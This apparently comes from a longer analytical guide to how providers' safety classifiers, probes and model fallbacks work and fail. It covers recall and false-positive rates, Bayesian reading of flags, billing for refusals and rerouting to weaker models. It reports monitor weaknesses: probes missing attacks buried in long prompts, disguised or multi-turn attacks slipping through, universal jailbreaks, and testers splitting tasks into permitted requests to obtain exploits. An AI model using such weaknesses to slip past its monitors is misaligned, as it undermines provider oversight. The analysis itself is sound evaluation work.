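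OpenAI uses the monitor to enforce a stricter limit than it trained into the models. For users outside its trusted access programmes, the monitor also blocks some dual-use work, such as large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities or troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. So when the monitor blocks a request that the model would have answered, both may be working as OpenAI intended.

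To test the monitor, OpenAI measured its recall, the share of truly high-risk examples that it flags:

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Reply | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are higher than those for the prompt or the reply alone, so they presumably count an example as caught if either one is flagged. If so, checking both in biology cuts the share of missed examples to about half of what the reply check misses alone. In cybersecurity, adding the prompt check raises recall by less than one percentage point, so the reply check alone would have caught nearly every dangerous example that the prompt check caught.

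The test was deliberately hard, mixing borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators had singled out, and synthetic examples, so the monitor may well catch more than 80.6% of ordinary cyber misuse. Skilled attackers could evade it more often than the test cases did, and the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing. OpenAI does not break the figures down by model, so they can't show whether Luna's lack of activation classifiers makes it less safe.

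Recall also means little without the false positive rate, because a monitor that flagged every conversation would have a recall of 100%. OpenAI also says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but this figure has the same problem. Potentially harmful activity could include a lot of legitimate work, and OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards get in the way of some harmless users.

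### Probes for Gemini

Cybersecurity seems to be harder for classifiers than biology. Kramár and colleagues suggest this is because attackers' and defenders' requests resemble both each other and ordinary programming. They test input checks for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced, and break down the errors in much more detail than Anthropic or OpenAI do.

The probes had the most trouble with long prompts. Gemini accepts around a million tokens, enough for several large codebases, and an attacker can place one harmful request among them. A simple linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a few suspicious tokens barely change the result when there are hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. It missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. Using only the highest-scoring tokens causes false alarms, because in a million tokens something nearly always looks suspicious.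 One such probe missed none of these attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It missed 3% of attacks in long prompts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless ones. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they instructed to act as a classifier:

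| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security requests flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks built up over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run and does about as well on simple attacks. It does much worse on attacks that develop over several messages or that another model has disguised. Even the larger model misses a fifth of the disguised ones. Some of the errors may come from wrong labels in the test data. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

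They also built a cascade with two thresholds, where Anthropic's probe has one. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, and the probe flags those above the upper one without using a larger model. Uncertain requests in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose classification replaces the probe's. The cascade sent about 8% of requests to Flash and made fewer errors than either model alone, at around a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since deployed probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, and the study informed that work.

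### Where providers set the threshold

Kramár and colleagues are unusually open about how they set the threshold for a flag. They chose the threshold with the lowest total of weighted errors, counting 50 points for a wrong flag on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a wrong flag on a harmless security request. They reason that attacks are very rare, that ordinary users should almost never be wrongly flagged, and that occasional mistakes with security questions are acceptable.

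The weights largely determine whose harmless requests get flagged. In the table above, the probe flagged harmless security requests almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because security requests look more like attacks. But the weights also make a wrong flag count 25 times less when the user works in security.

The right threshold also depends on what follows a flag. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude assess conversations for signs of harm just after it replies, on every model from Fable 5 onwards and across much of its traffic. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that these self-assessments can't block anything and go to offline monitoring, where users don't see them. On Fable 5, they picked out 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive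 classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate may be acceptable when a flag only suggests that a conversation deserves another look, but it would be very high for a system that blocks replies, which would wrongly refuse 100 in every 10,000 harmless conversations. The 78% measures only agreement with the other classifier, so it doesn't account for attacks that fool both.

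Providers tell users little about how these scores are produced. OpenAI let outside testers see the classifiers' labels in real time and read the safety reasoner's written reasoning, but it keeps both from the public because attackers could use them to find weak points. Users whose requests are blocked by mistake can't see them either.

Like the model itself, a check that reads only one conversation can miss a project spread over many chats, and providers have begun to give their checks more to read. For Astra, OpenAI gives its monitors more context when they check users it considers high-risk, to catch abuse that runs across conversations. In November 2026, Anthropic launched a test version of a similar check for business customers with zero data retention, whose requests its older safeguards could only screen one at a time. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity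 without retaining your data* (2026) explains, the conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, and an automated system looks for patterns across them. When it finds one, it creates a report that contains no prompts or replies, which the customer's security team can retrieve and investigate.

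## What a classifier flag establishes

Because harmful requests are rare, a flagged request is often more likely to be harmless than harmful, even when the classifier is very accurate.

### From "flagged" to "harmful"

In this invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 95 harmful requests and about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 16% of the flagged requests are harmful.

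This happens although the flag is strong evidence. Before the check, the odds that a given request is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two detection rates:

95% ÷ 0.05% = 1,900

The odds that the request is harmful rise to 1,900 to 9,999, which is again a probability of 16%. That is about 1,600 times the initial probability, but the request is still probably harmless.

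The result depends heavily on prevalence, meaning how common harmful requests are. Here is the same classifier with different traffic:

| Harmful requests per million | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 495 | 95% |

With these error rates, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about one request in 1,900 is harmful. Catching all 100 harmful requests in the original example would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 16% to 17%. Cutting the number of wrong flags by 90% instead would raise it to 66%.

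Providers don't publish how common harmful requests are, and they can only estimate it because they don't know how many their checks have missed. Serious attempts to build a weapon are presumably very rare.

Prevalence also differs between groups of users, so a flag on a verified security firm's account is weaker evidence of harm than the same flag on an account opened an hour ago. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" as one way the company is trying to block fewer legitimate requests, but doesn't list them.

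A second check can help a lot, because 16% of the requests it examines are harmful, compared with 0.01% for the first check. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, more than 99% of the requests flagged by both checks would be harmful. In practice the errors overlap, since both checks can flag a news report about ransomware for the same reason. Repeated flags on one account can also be the same error repeated, if they all come from one legitimate task.

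### Two kinds of mistake

The example treated every request as either harmful or harmless. Anthropic's four cyber categories are less tidy. Its framework for Fable 5 set them out as follows:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, hiding an intrusion from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) | Block until access controls improve |
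| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Even a correct flag for prohibited use shows only what kind of help was requested, not whether the user is an attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including ways of evading security software. It blocks these techniques because they help attackers far more than defenders.

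The same request can also move between risk categories over time. Anthropic classified finding a software flaw as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't easily find it, and as low-risk if they could. A competitor's new model could therefore make a high-risk request low-risk.

The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. It is partly meant to limit the effect of small jailbreaks. If an attacker's wording makes a request look slightly safer than it is, a borderline request may get past the classifier, but a request for a working exploit should still score above the lowered threshold. Anthropic argues that the bypass Amazon found in June 2026 was minor in this sense. It mostly led Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities that weaker models could also find. In one case Fable 5 wrote code to demonstrate an exploit, but every other model Anthropic tested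 could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The classifier Anthropic trained in response to the bypass flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

Because of the margin, calling a block a mistake can mean either that the request was harmless or that Anthropic didn't intend to block that kind of request. Blocking a penetration tester with a valid contract is a mistake only in the first sense, since her work is harmless but Anthropic meant to block penetration testing. If the classifier blocks a programmer who is reading his own server's logs, it is wrong in both senses, although Anthropic chose the threshold knowing that such failures would happen.

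Published error rates can use either meaning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", so the penetration tester doesn't count as one. Anthropic's earlier framework used the term for "genuinely benign prompts being blocked", which could include her prompts.

A change in the rule can then look like an improvement in accuracy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the new cyber safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, partly because the model is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block some of those requests. The 60% figure makes sense if Anthropic judged the old blocks by the new rule, but then some of the reduction reflects a more permissive policy and would have appeared even if the classifier had become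 no better at telling requests apart.

Harm can also occur when a classifier applies the provider's policy correctly. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours testing them and reported 11 possible breaks. In 10 of them, according to Anthropic, the testers had split the task into defensive or educational requests that the company's policy allows. Four of these attempts produced a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps.

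### Text the user did not write

The classifiers on Anthropic's recent models check everything the model reads, including the latest message, files, web search results, the model's memory of the user, and material from connectors, which link Claude to services such as an email account. Anthropic therefore warns that a fallback can be "triggered by content you didn't type".

A school secretary might connect her inbox to an AI assistant and ask for a summary of the week's messages. One of them is a warning from the IT department, with the code of a malicious attachment pasted into it. A classifier might flag the exchange, and it would be right that the text contains malware. But the flag is almost no evidence about the secretary, who didn't write the code, may never have opened the message, and asked for nothing to do with hacking.

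When a model reads emails or web pages for a user, anyone who wrote them, including a stranger, could in principle trigger a flag on the user's account, deliberately or not.

One document can also trigger several flags, because it stays in the conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* suggests editing the previous message before switching back to the stronger model, but that doesn't remove an email the model has already read. If the secretary keeps switching back, she could collect five flags from one email, and counting them as five separate incidents would greatly overstate the evidence against her.

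The flagged wording may also come from an app's developer. Anthropic has a classifier for attempts to make a model reproduce its internal reasoning, which competitors could use to train their own models. Anthropic lists common triggers that look ordinary, such as a "reasoning" field that the developer's software asks the model to fill in. The instruction may be in the app's system prompt or in a tool description. A customer's question to a travel app about train times could then be blocked because of wording she has never seen.

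### How much harmless work the checks block

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with safeguards it described as stricter than ideal. Most figures on overblocking since then come from the providers themselves. Outside evidence comes mainly from organisations that run benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects results from several of them, including the testing companies Artificial Analysis and Vals AI. An anonymous tester also gave the model 120 harmless exam questions and published the results as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*.

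| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 sessions in which a safeguard triggered, at launch | Under 5% on average | Anthropic |
| Tasks in a general index on which Fable 5 fell back | About 8% | Artificial Analysis |
| Tasks that Fable 5 refused in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | About 35% | The test's evaluators |
| Harmless exam questions blocked | 36% (43 of 120) | Anonymous tester |
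| Biology fallbacks after the August revision | Down about 85% | Anthropic |
| Cyber interventions per Claude Code session, Fable 5.1 against Fable 5 | Down about 60% | Anthropic |
| Potentially harmful cyber activity that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block, against earlier models | About ten times more | OpenAI |

If safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, as reported at launch, then under 5% of sessions contained a wrongful block. But that figure averages over many people who never ask about biology or security. In benchmark tests, Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted those refusals as failures. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered nearly 38% of all the questions on the test after Fable 5's safeguards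 had blocked them.

The anonymous test shows the same split between subjects. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, along with 11 of 15 on virology, 9 of 15 on chemistry and 8 of 15 on medicine. They blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and none of the 15 on computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

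*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* emphasizes that school biology fared worse than virology, but with 15 questions per subject, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The gap between biology and philosophy is far too large to be due to chance.

If a check flags every question about biology, harmful or not, the ratio that was 1,900 in the first example falls to 1. A flag then establishes only that the question was about biology, and doesn't change the odds that it was harmful.

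The classifier was working as Anthropic had planned when it blocked the harmless giraffe question. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company intentionally launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked", because misuse could be catastrophic and a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

For the August revision, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to detail which harmless uses are exempt, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data. It then checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful requests and dual-use research. Fable 5 should now answer most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology itself. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

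Anthropic reports an 85% fall in fallbacks but gives no rate before or after. If almost all biology requests fell back at launch and people kept asking the same things, about 15% would still fall back. If the new classifier also misses no more harmful requests than the old one did, the harmful share of its flags would be nearly seven times as high as before. That is a real gain, but almost all flags could still be on harmless requests. If one flag in 100,000 was harmful before, about one in 15,000 would be now.

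The same 85% figure has since appeared with different scopes. In its September announcement, Anthropic applied it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports it as 85% fewer interventions on "medical or biology questions", which a virologist could easily misread as covering their own questions. Axios also quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

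To test cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sampled traffic from two older Opus models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of them each set of safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. The language model could judge the sessions only from their text, so the test measures how often the safeguards block work that looks defensive. The trained model itself seems to cause very little overblocking. In a separate Anthropic test on sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests with the classifiers off.

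OpenAI's tenfold figure may imply some overblocking, though it doesn't measure it. If the earlier safeguards already stopped more than a tenth of the truly harmful requests, the new ones can't stop ten times as many, because there aren't that many. In that case, if the tenfold increase refers to similar traffic, a smaller share of what OpenAI blocks must now be harmful. This conclusion would fail if Sol attracted many more attackers than earlier models did, which is possible because it is better at cybersecurity.

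### Charging for refusals

Since a flag is weak evidence about a user, it makes sense for providers to attach heavier consequences only where they trust the classifier more. Anthropic's billing rules are a small example. When a classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for the request if the category is biology, the development of competing AI models, or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but not if it is cybersecurity or other harms. It charges in the categories where it measures "low volumes of false positives, as of September 2026", and it may change the list as its measurements change.

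Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. An attacker looking for a jailbreak may send thousands of variations of a request, which would cost almost nothing if blocked attempts were free. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, so a blocked request of 2,000 tokens would cost two cents. At that length, the 198,000 attempts in Anthropic's bounty programme would have cost almost $4,000. That is enough to discourage casual automated probing, but probably not a well-funded group.

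One objection to charging for flagged requests is that honest users pay for the provider's mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that beneficial work in the life sciences and harmless work in machine learning can trigger the categories it charges for. The charge is trivial for a short question, but a researcher who submits 300,000 tokens of lab notes could pay $3 for no answer. If the request then goes to a weaker model, she also pays for that model's answer.

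A low false-positive rate doesn't fully resolve the objection. In the invented example, the classifier flagged only 0.05% of harmless requests, yet five out of six flags were wrong. If the provider billed for those flags, most of the bills would go to people who had done nothing harmful. To resolve the objection, Anthropic would have to publish the share of charged refusals that were mistaken. It has published neither that share nor the rates behind its choice of categories.

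Anthropic means to block dual-use virology on Fable 5, so blocking a vaccine researcher doesn't count as a false positive under the definition in its system card. Nor does blocking a developer whose software does request the model's reasoning, even for an innocent purpose. Both users can be blocked repeatedly while the measured false positive rate stays low.

Intervening on requests about developing AI models is harder to justify on safety grounds, because Anthropic says its commercial terms restrict the use of Claude to build competing models. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, welcomed Anthropic's decision in June to make these interventions visible, but thought dropping the category altogether would be much better.

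Unbilled refusals still count against the customer's rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given time. This slows an attacker with one account without charging honest users. It does less against an attacker with many accounts, and Anthropic describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to extract a model's abilities and train a competitor. Billing for refusals has the advantage that the attacker's cost grows with the number of attempts, however many accounts they use.

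Charges also stop reflecting confidence once a reply has begun. If a classifier stops a reply partway through, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already written, whatever the category, and tells developers to discard that text. A security engineer whose request is wrongly blocked therefore pays nothing if the classifier stops it at the start, but pays if the classifier stops the reply a few sentences in. Anthropic invites users to report blocks they think are wrong, but its help pages don't offer a refund.

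## Fallback to a less capable model

A provider can reduce the effect of a mistaken flag with a safety fallback, in which a less capable model replies in place of the one the user chose. If a vet asks Claude Fable 5 how a certain poison affects dogs and a classifier flags the question, a less capable Claude model answers it and she sees a notice about the switch.

Providers also switch models for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) explains that ChatGPT has a router that picks between quick chat models and slower reasoning models based on the conversation. An easy question can therefore go to a cheaper model. Many online services also switch to a backup when their main system is overloaded, but Anthropic's fallback sends a request to the weaker model only when a classifier stops it. If Fable is overloaded, the developer's software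 gets an error. Users may also choose a smaller model because it is faster or cheaper. The name of the model that replied therefore doesn't show why that model was used.

A fallback differs from a refusal or a plain block because the user still gets an answer to the original request.

### Which model answers

On Anthropic's recent models, the category that the classifier reports, such as cybersecurity or biology, determines whether a weaker model answers or the block stands. Anthropic gives these routes for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which belong to the tier below Fable:

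| Category of request | Sent to Opus 5 | Sent to Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits or penetration testing | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology or toxicology | No fallback; Opus 5 applies safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's | Opus 5 answers |
| Some work on developing frontier language models | No fallback; Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers |
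| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Block stands | Block stands |

Opus 5 handles biology questions itself because Anthropic considers it less able than Fable 5 to carry out the long research projects that could lead to dangerous discoveries. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

Anthropic seems to send each kind of flagged request to the most capable model it trusts with it. This would explain why penetration testing requests go to the older Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 5, which would also flag them. The Fable models follow the same pattern. For the newest version, biology requests now go to Opus 5 and cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

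At the June launch, Anthropic also sent suspected distillation attempts to Opus 4.8. Its developer guide now recommends no fallback for requests to reproduce the model's reasoning, and tells developers to change the prompt instead. Presumably a competitor could learn from the weaker model's reasoning too.

In Claude's own apps, switching to a weaker model after a flag is on by default. If a user turns it off, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model manually. Over the API, developers have to opt in. They can accept the route that Anthropic recommends for each category or list up to three models, which the API tries in order. Leaving the choice to developers makes sense, because a developer who has tested a medical app with one model may not want a different model to answer patients. But if a developer never sets up a fallback, their users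 get no answer where users of the Claude app would get one.

Even with a fallback in place, some requests go unanswered. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, which may block the request again. If the fallback model has reached its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal and suggests a model to try directly. An agent that passes parts of a job to other models needs a fallback setting on each of those calls, because the setting on the main request doesn't carry over. Developers can easily miss these refusals because the API returns them as successful responses, which ordinary error monitoring doesn't catch. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and set an alert for when the two counts differ.

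### Stops before and during a reply

If the classifier stops a request before the chosen model has written anything, the weaker model writes the whole reply. The user waits a little longer because the weaker model starts only after the first attempt has failed.

Fallback is more complicated when a classifier stops Fable partway through a reply. Suppose Fable has already streamed two paragraphs to the vet. She keeps both, and the weaker model continues from there. It receives the text Fable wrote but not Fable's internal reasoning, so it may not continue the answer as Fable would have. If the vet's app waits for complete replies instead of streaming them, the API leaves out Fable's paragraphs, and the weaker model starts the answer again without receiving them.

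A streamed reply can therefore contain text from two models. The API marks where the second model takes over, but the label at the start of the stream still names Fable, because Fable started the reply. Software that reads only this label will attribute the whole answer to Fable.

### How long the switch lasts

The same flagged text would probably stop the chosen model again at the next message. To spare customers the cost of these failed attempts, the API records which model answered and sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model for about an hour. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. The API recognises the conversation by a hash, a short code computed from its text, so it doesn't need to store the messages for this purpose. The API may still try the chosen model again at any time.

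In the Claude apps, the switch lasts for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes the model back.

Both arrangements extend the effect of a flag from one request to a whole conversation. If the vet next asks for help wording a reminder about vaccinations, the weaker model answers that too, even though no classifier flagged the request. If a conversation has one flagged question followed by nine ordinary ones, counting every answer from the weaker model as a flag would give ten flags instead of one. The switch requires no evidence beyond the original flag, so it is no better a guide to the user's intentions than the flag itself.

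### Two models under one score

Fallback complicates testing because a single score may reflect the work of two models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI gave Fable 5 two scores on GPQA Diamond: 93.18% with Opus 4.8's help, which ranked second, and 55.56% without it, which ranked 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, which presumably has far fewer tasks that set off the classifiers, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

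The higher GPQA score is close to what users of the Claude app get, because Opus 4.8 automatically answers the questions that the classifiers block. The lower score is what a developer gets over the API without a fallback. Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows. Scoring only the questions it answered would leave an unrepresentative sample of the test, because the classifiers remove questions by subject.

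On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it carried out alone, 17.6% of those in which the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 suggest that the switched tasks were no harder than the others, since it passed 23.8% in the comparison with Fable's unswitched tasks and 24.0% overall. The lower pass rate more likely came from the weaker model or the disruption of changing models in the middle of a task. The size of the effect is uncertain because the reported figures are slightly inconsistent. If the switch had affected 35% of tasks, as reported, Fable's overall rate should have been about 21%, not 22.0%.

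Evaluators also had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work, because Claude Code recorded a switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. *Fallbacks*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its testing software, warns that without a fallback, a refused task typically scores zero, the same as a failed one. In a test for dangerous abilities, that could make a capable model look harmless. The software now records which model produced each reply, and evaluators can set it to report an error when a model refuses.

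Readers of providers' own results need to check the same thing. Anthropic reports most of Fable 5.2's scores with the safeguards on, but the cybersecurity and protein design scores come from Mythos 5.2, a version for vetted users. An ordinary user of Fable 5.2 can't expect the 76.3% that Anthropic reports on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test. The safeguards made little difference on a scientific research test for which Anthropic gives both scores. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

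### Is a weaker answer better than none?

Anthropic argued at Fable 5's launch that an answer from Opus 4.8 is "a far better experience than an outright refusal". A fallback is safe only if the danger comes from a capability the weaker model lacks, and if the weaker model has adequate safeguards against the harm it could still do. Anthropic's argument also assumes that most people whose requests the classifiers flag are legitimate users, and that a weaker answer serves them better than none.

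The assumption about capability fits some tasks much better than others. Anthropic describes Fable's safeguards as "designed to block access to Mythos-level capabilities", which include finding and exploiting software flaws and carrying out the many stages of a cyberattack. In biology, Anthropic tested whether models could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task.

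A fallback reduces risk only for tasks that the stronger model can do and the weaker one can't. It offers little protection against some simpler attacks because the weaker model can do the harmful part just as well, as in the bypass Amazon reported and some of Trajectory Labs' tests.

Many flagged requests fall outside that group because they are harmless. Understanding AI found that "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a downgrade in the days after launch. The switch made little difference to the user, since Opus 4.8 can explain protein well, but it also prevented no harm, since the explanation is harmless whichever model gives it.

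New releases can quickly change which models are safe to use as a fallback. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% on CyScenarioBench and 82.6% on a protein design test, compared with 61.7% and 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, the September version for vetted users. On these tests, Opus 5.5 outscores a model from the tier above that Anthropic restricted because of its capabilities. This helps explain why Anthropic put Fable-like biology classifiers on Opus 5.5 and why flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 instead.

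The evidence on the safeguards of Opus 4.8, the weaker model, is mixed. An outside tester rated Fable 5's cyber safeguards the most robust of any model it had tested, including Opus 4.8. Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's harmful single-message requests, even when the tester used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. A fallback therefore sends a suspicious request to a model with weaker safeguards. This is less of a concern because Opus 4.8 is publicly available, so an attacker could have started there, and its safeguards only need to be adequate for what it can do.

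It is harder to know what an attacker could achieve with both models together. Anthropic reports that its classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but for this test it set Fable to block requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. The result is good evidence that the classifiers recognised those tasks, but the test didn't measure how far someone would get if Fable did the steps that look harmless and Opus 4.8 attempted the rest. The tests also didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards.

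Most flagged users are probably legitimate, because serious attackers are rare and Anthropic deliberately flags many harmless requests. Defensive work still sets off the classifiers on the newest model. Le Goff, in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, mentions an independent test in which a request for a plan to make an application more secure fell back to Opus 4.8. The 55% in the title is Anthropic's own figure for the drop in blocks from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in early use. It counts all blocks, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are mistakes.

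The weaker model can serve these users well when a question has a clear answer, such as a student's hard science question. Fable 5 alone answered 55.56% of the GPQA questions correctly, so it can have refused at most 44.44%. Having Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions raised the score by 37.62 percentage points. If Fable 5 refused the same questions in both tests, Opus 4.8 got at least about 85% of them right (37.62 ÷ 44.44).

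On the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam, by contrast, the pass rate was about a quarter lower when Opus 4.8 took over. A failed task is easy to recognise if the user can test the result. A plausible but incomplete answer, such as a security plan that omits a serious weakness, leaves her worse off than no answer, because with no answer she would know to look elsewhere. Anthropic's notice helps because she then knows to check the work more carefully. A user who would rather stop than continue with a weaker model can turn off switching.

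A fallback also lets a provider set a lower threshold for flagging requests, because a false positive gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of none. Anthropic's near-total block on biology at Fable 5's launch would have been much harder to defend if Opus 4.8 hadn't answered most of the requests. Developers who haven't set up a fallback fare worst, because their users face classifiers tuned for a product that has one and get no answer when a request is flagged.

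### Model switching at OpenAI

OpenAI has switched models for safety reasons in at least two cases, only one of which involved a weaker model. In the other case, OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. The switch was meant to give a more careful answer to someone who might be at risk. OpenAI said reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and better resist attempts to manipulate them.

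Some users still experienced the switch as a loss. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responding to strong reactions from users of GPT-4o, an older model. Turley said that the system decides message by message and switches only temporarily. A sensitive message should therefore not affect the rest of the conversation, although it can under Anthropic's sticky routing. He added that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Users would have to suspect a switch to ask, however, whereas Anthropic labels the reply. Neither the announcement nor Turley's statement includes a figure for how often the system switches models by mistake.

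A closer parallel to Anthropic's fallback is OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that looked for suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity. At first, OpenAI mostly applied these checks at the account level, so a programmer could lose the better model for unrelated work as well. This made the reroute much more like an account restriction than Anthropic's fallback is. Affected users could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining a trusted access programme, which required individuals to verify their identity. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

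The case for rerouting was also weaker than for Fable 5. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" cybersecurity capability, the level at which its rules require extra safeguards. But it acknowledged in the model's system card that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level. If the model hadn't, sending requests to GPT-5.2 would have prevented little harm, while legitimate users would still have lost the better coding model.

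OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and warned that it might occasionally reroute legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. *Cyber Safety* gives no figures for the rerouted traffic or the mistakes. Users' reports can't establish a rate, but they show that the switch was hard to notice. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user quoted the company's plan to add notices to all versions of Codex, so at least some users had no notice at first. The user also quoted a stricter rule for the API, under which OpenAI could temporarily revoke access to the model and return an error.

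Another user described working with GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning when it suddenly became slower and felt different. He turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had produced the reply (*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, 2026). He could not tell from the log why the model had changed, because a correct flag, a mistaken flag and a technical fault would all have left the same entry. Both models have since been retired in Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, according to the title of a later forum thread (*GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*), so subscribers can no longer encounter this switch.

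## Delayed and withheld responses

A provider can make the user wait while it runs a further check, instead of switching models. If the check passes, the chosen model's reply appears late. If it fails, the provider withholds the reply, or the rest of it.

### Why a reply is slow

Users can easily mistake a safety check for one of the other reasons that a chat product makes them wait:

| Reason for the wait | What ends it |
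|---|---|
| Heavy load, a fault, or a model that reasons for a long time | The system recovers or the model finishes |
| Rate limit | Time passes, and the user sends the request again |
| Pause for human approval | A person lets the task continue or stops it |
| Safety check | The check passes or fails, and the user does nothing |

A fault can produce the same symptoms as a rate limit. In one outage, OpenAI traced slow API replies and rejected Codex requests to a faulty configuration change. The rejected requests returned error 429, the standard code for sending too many requests.

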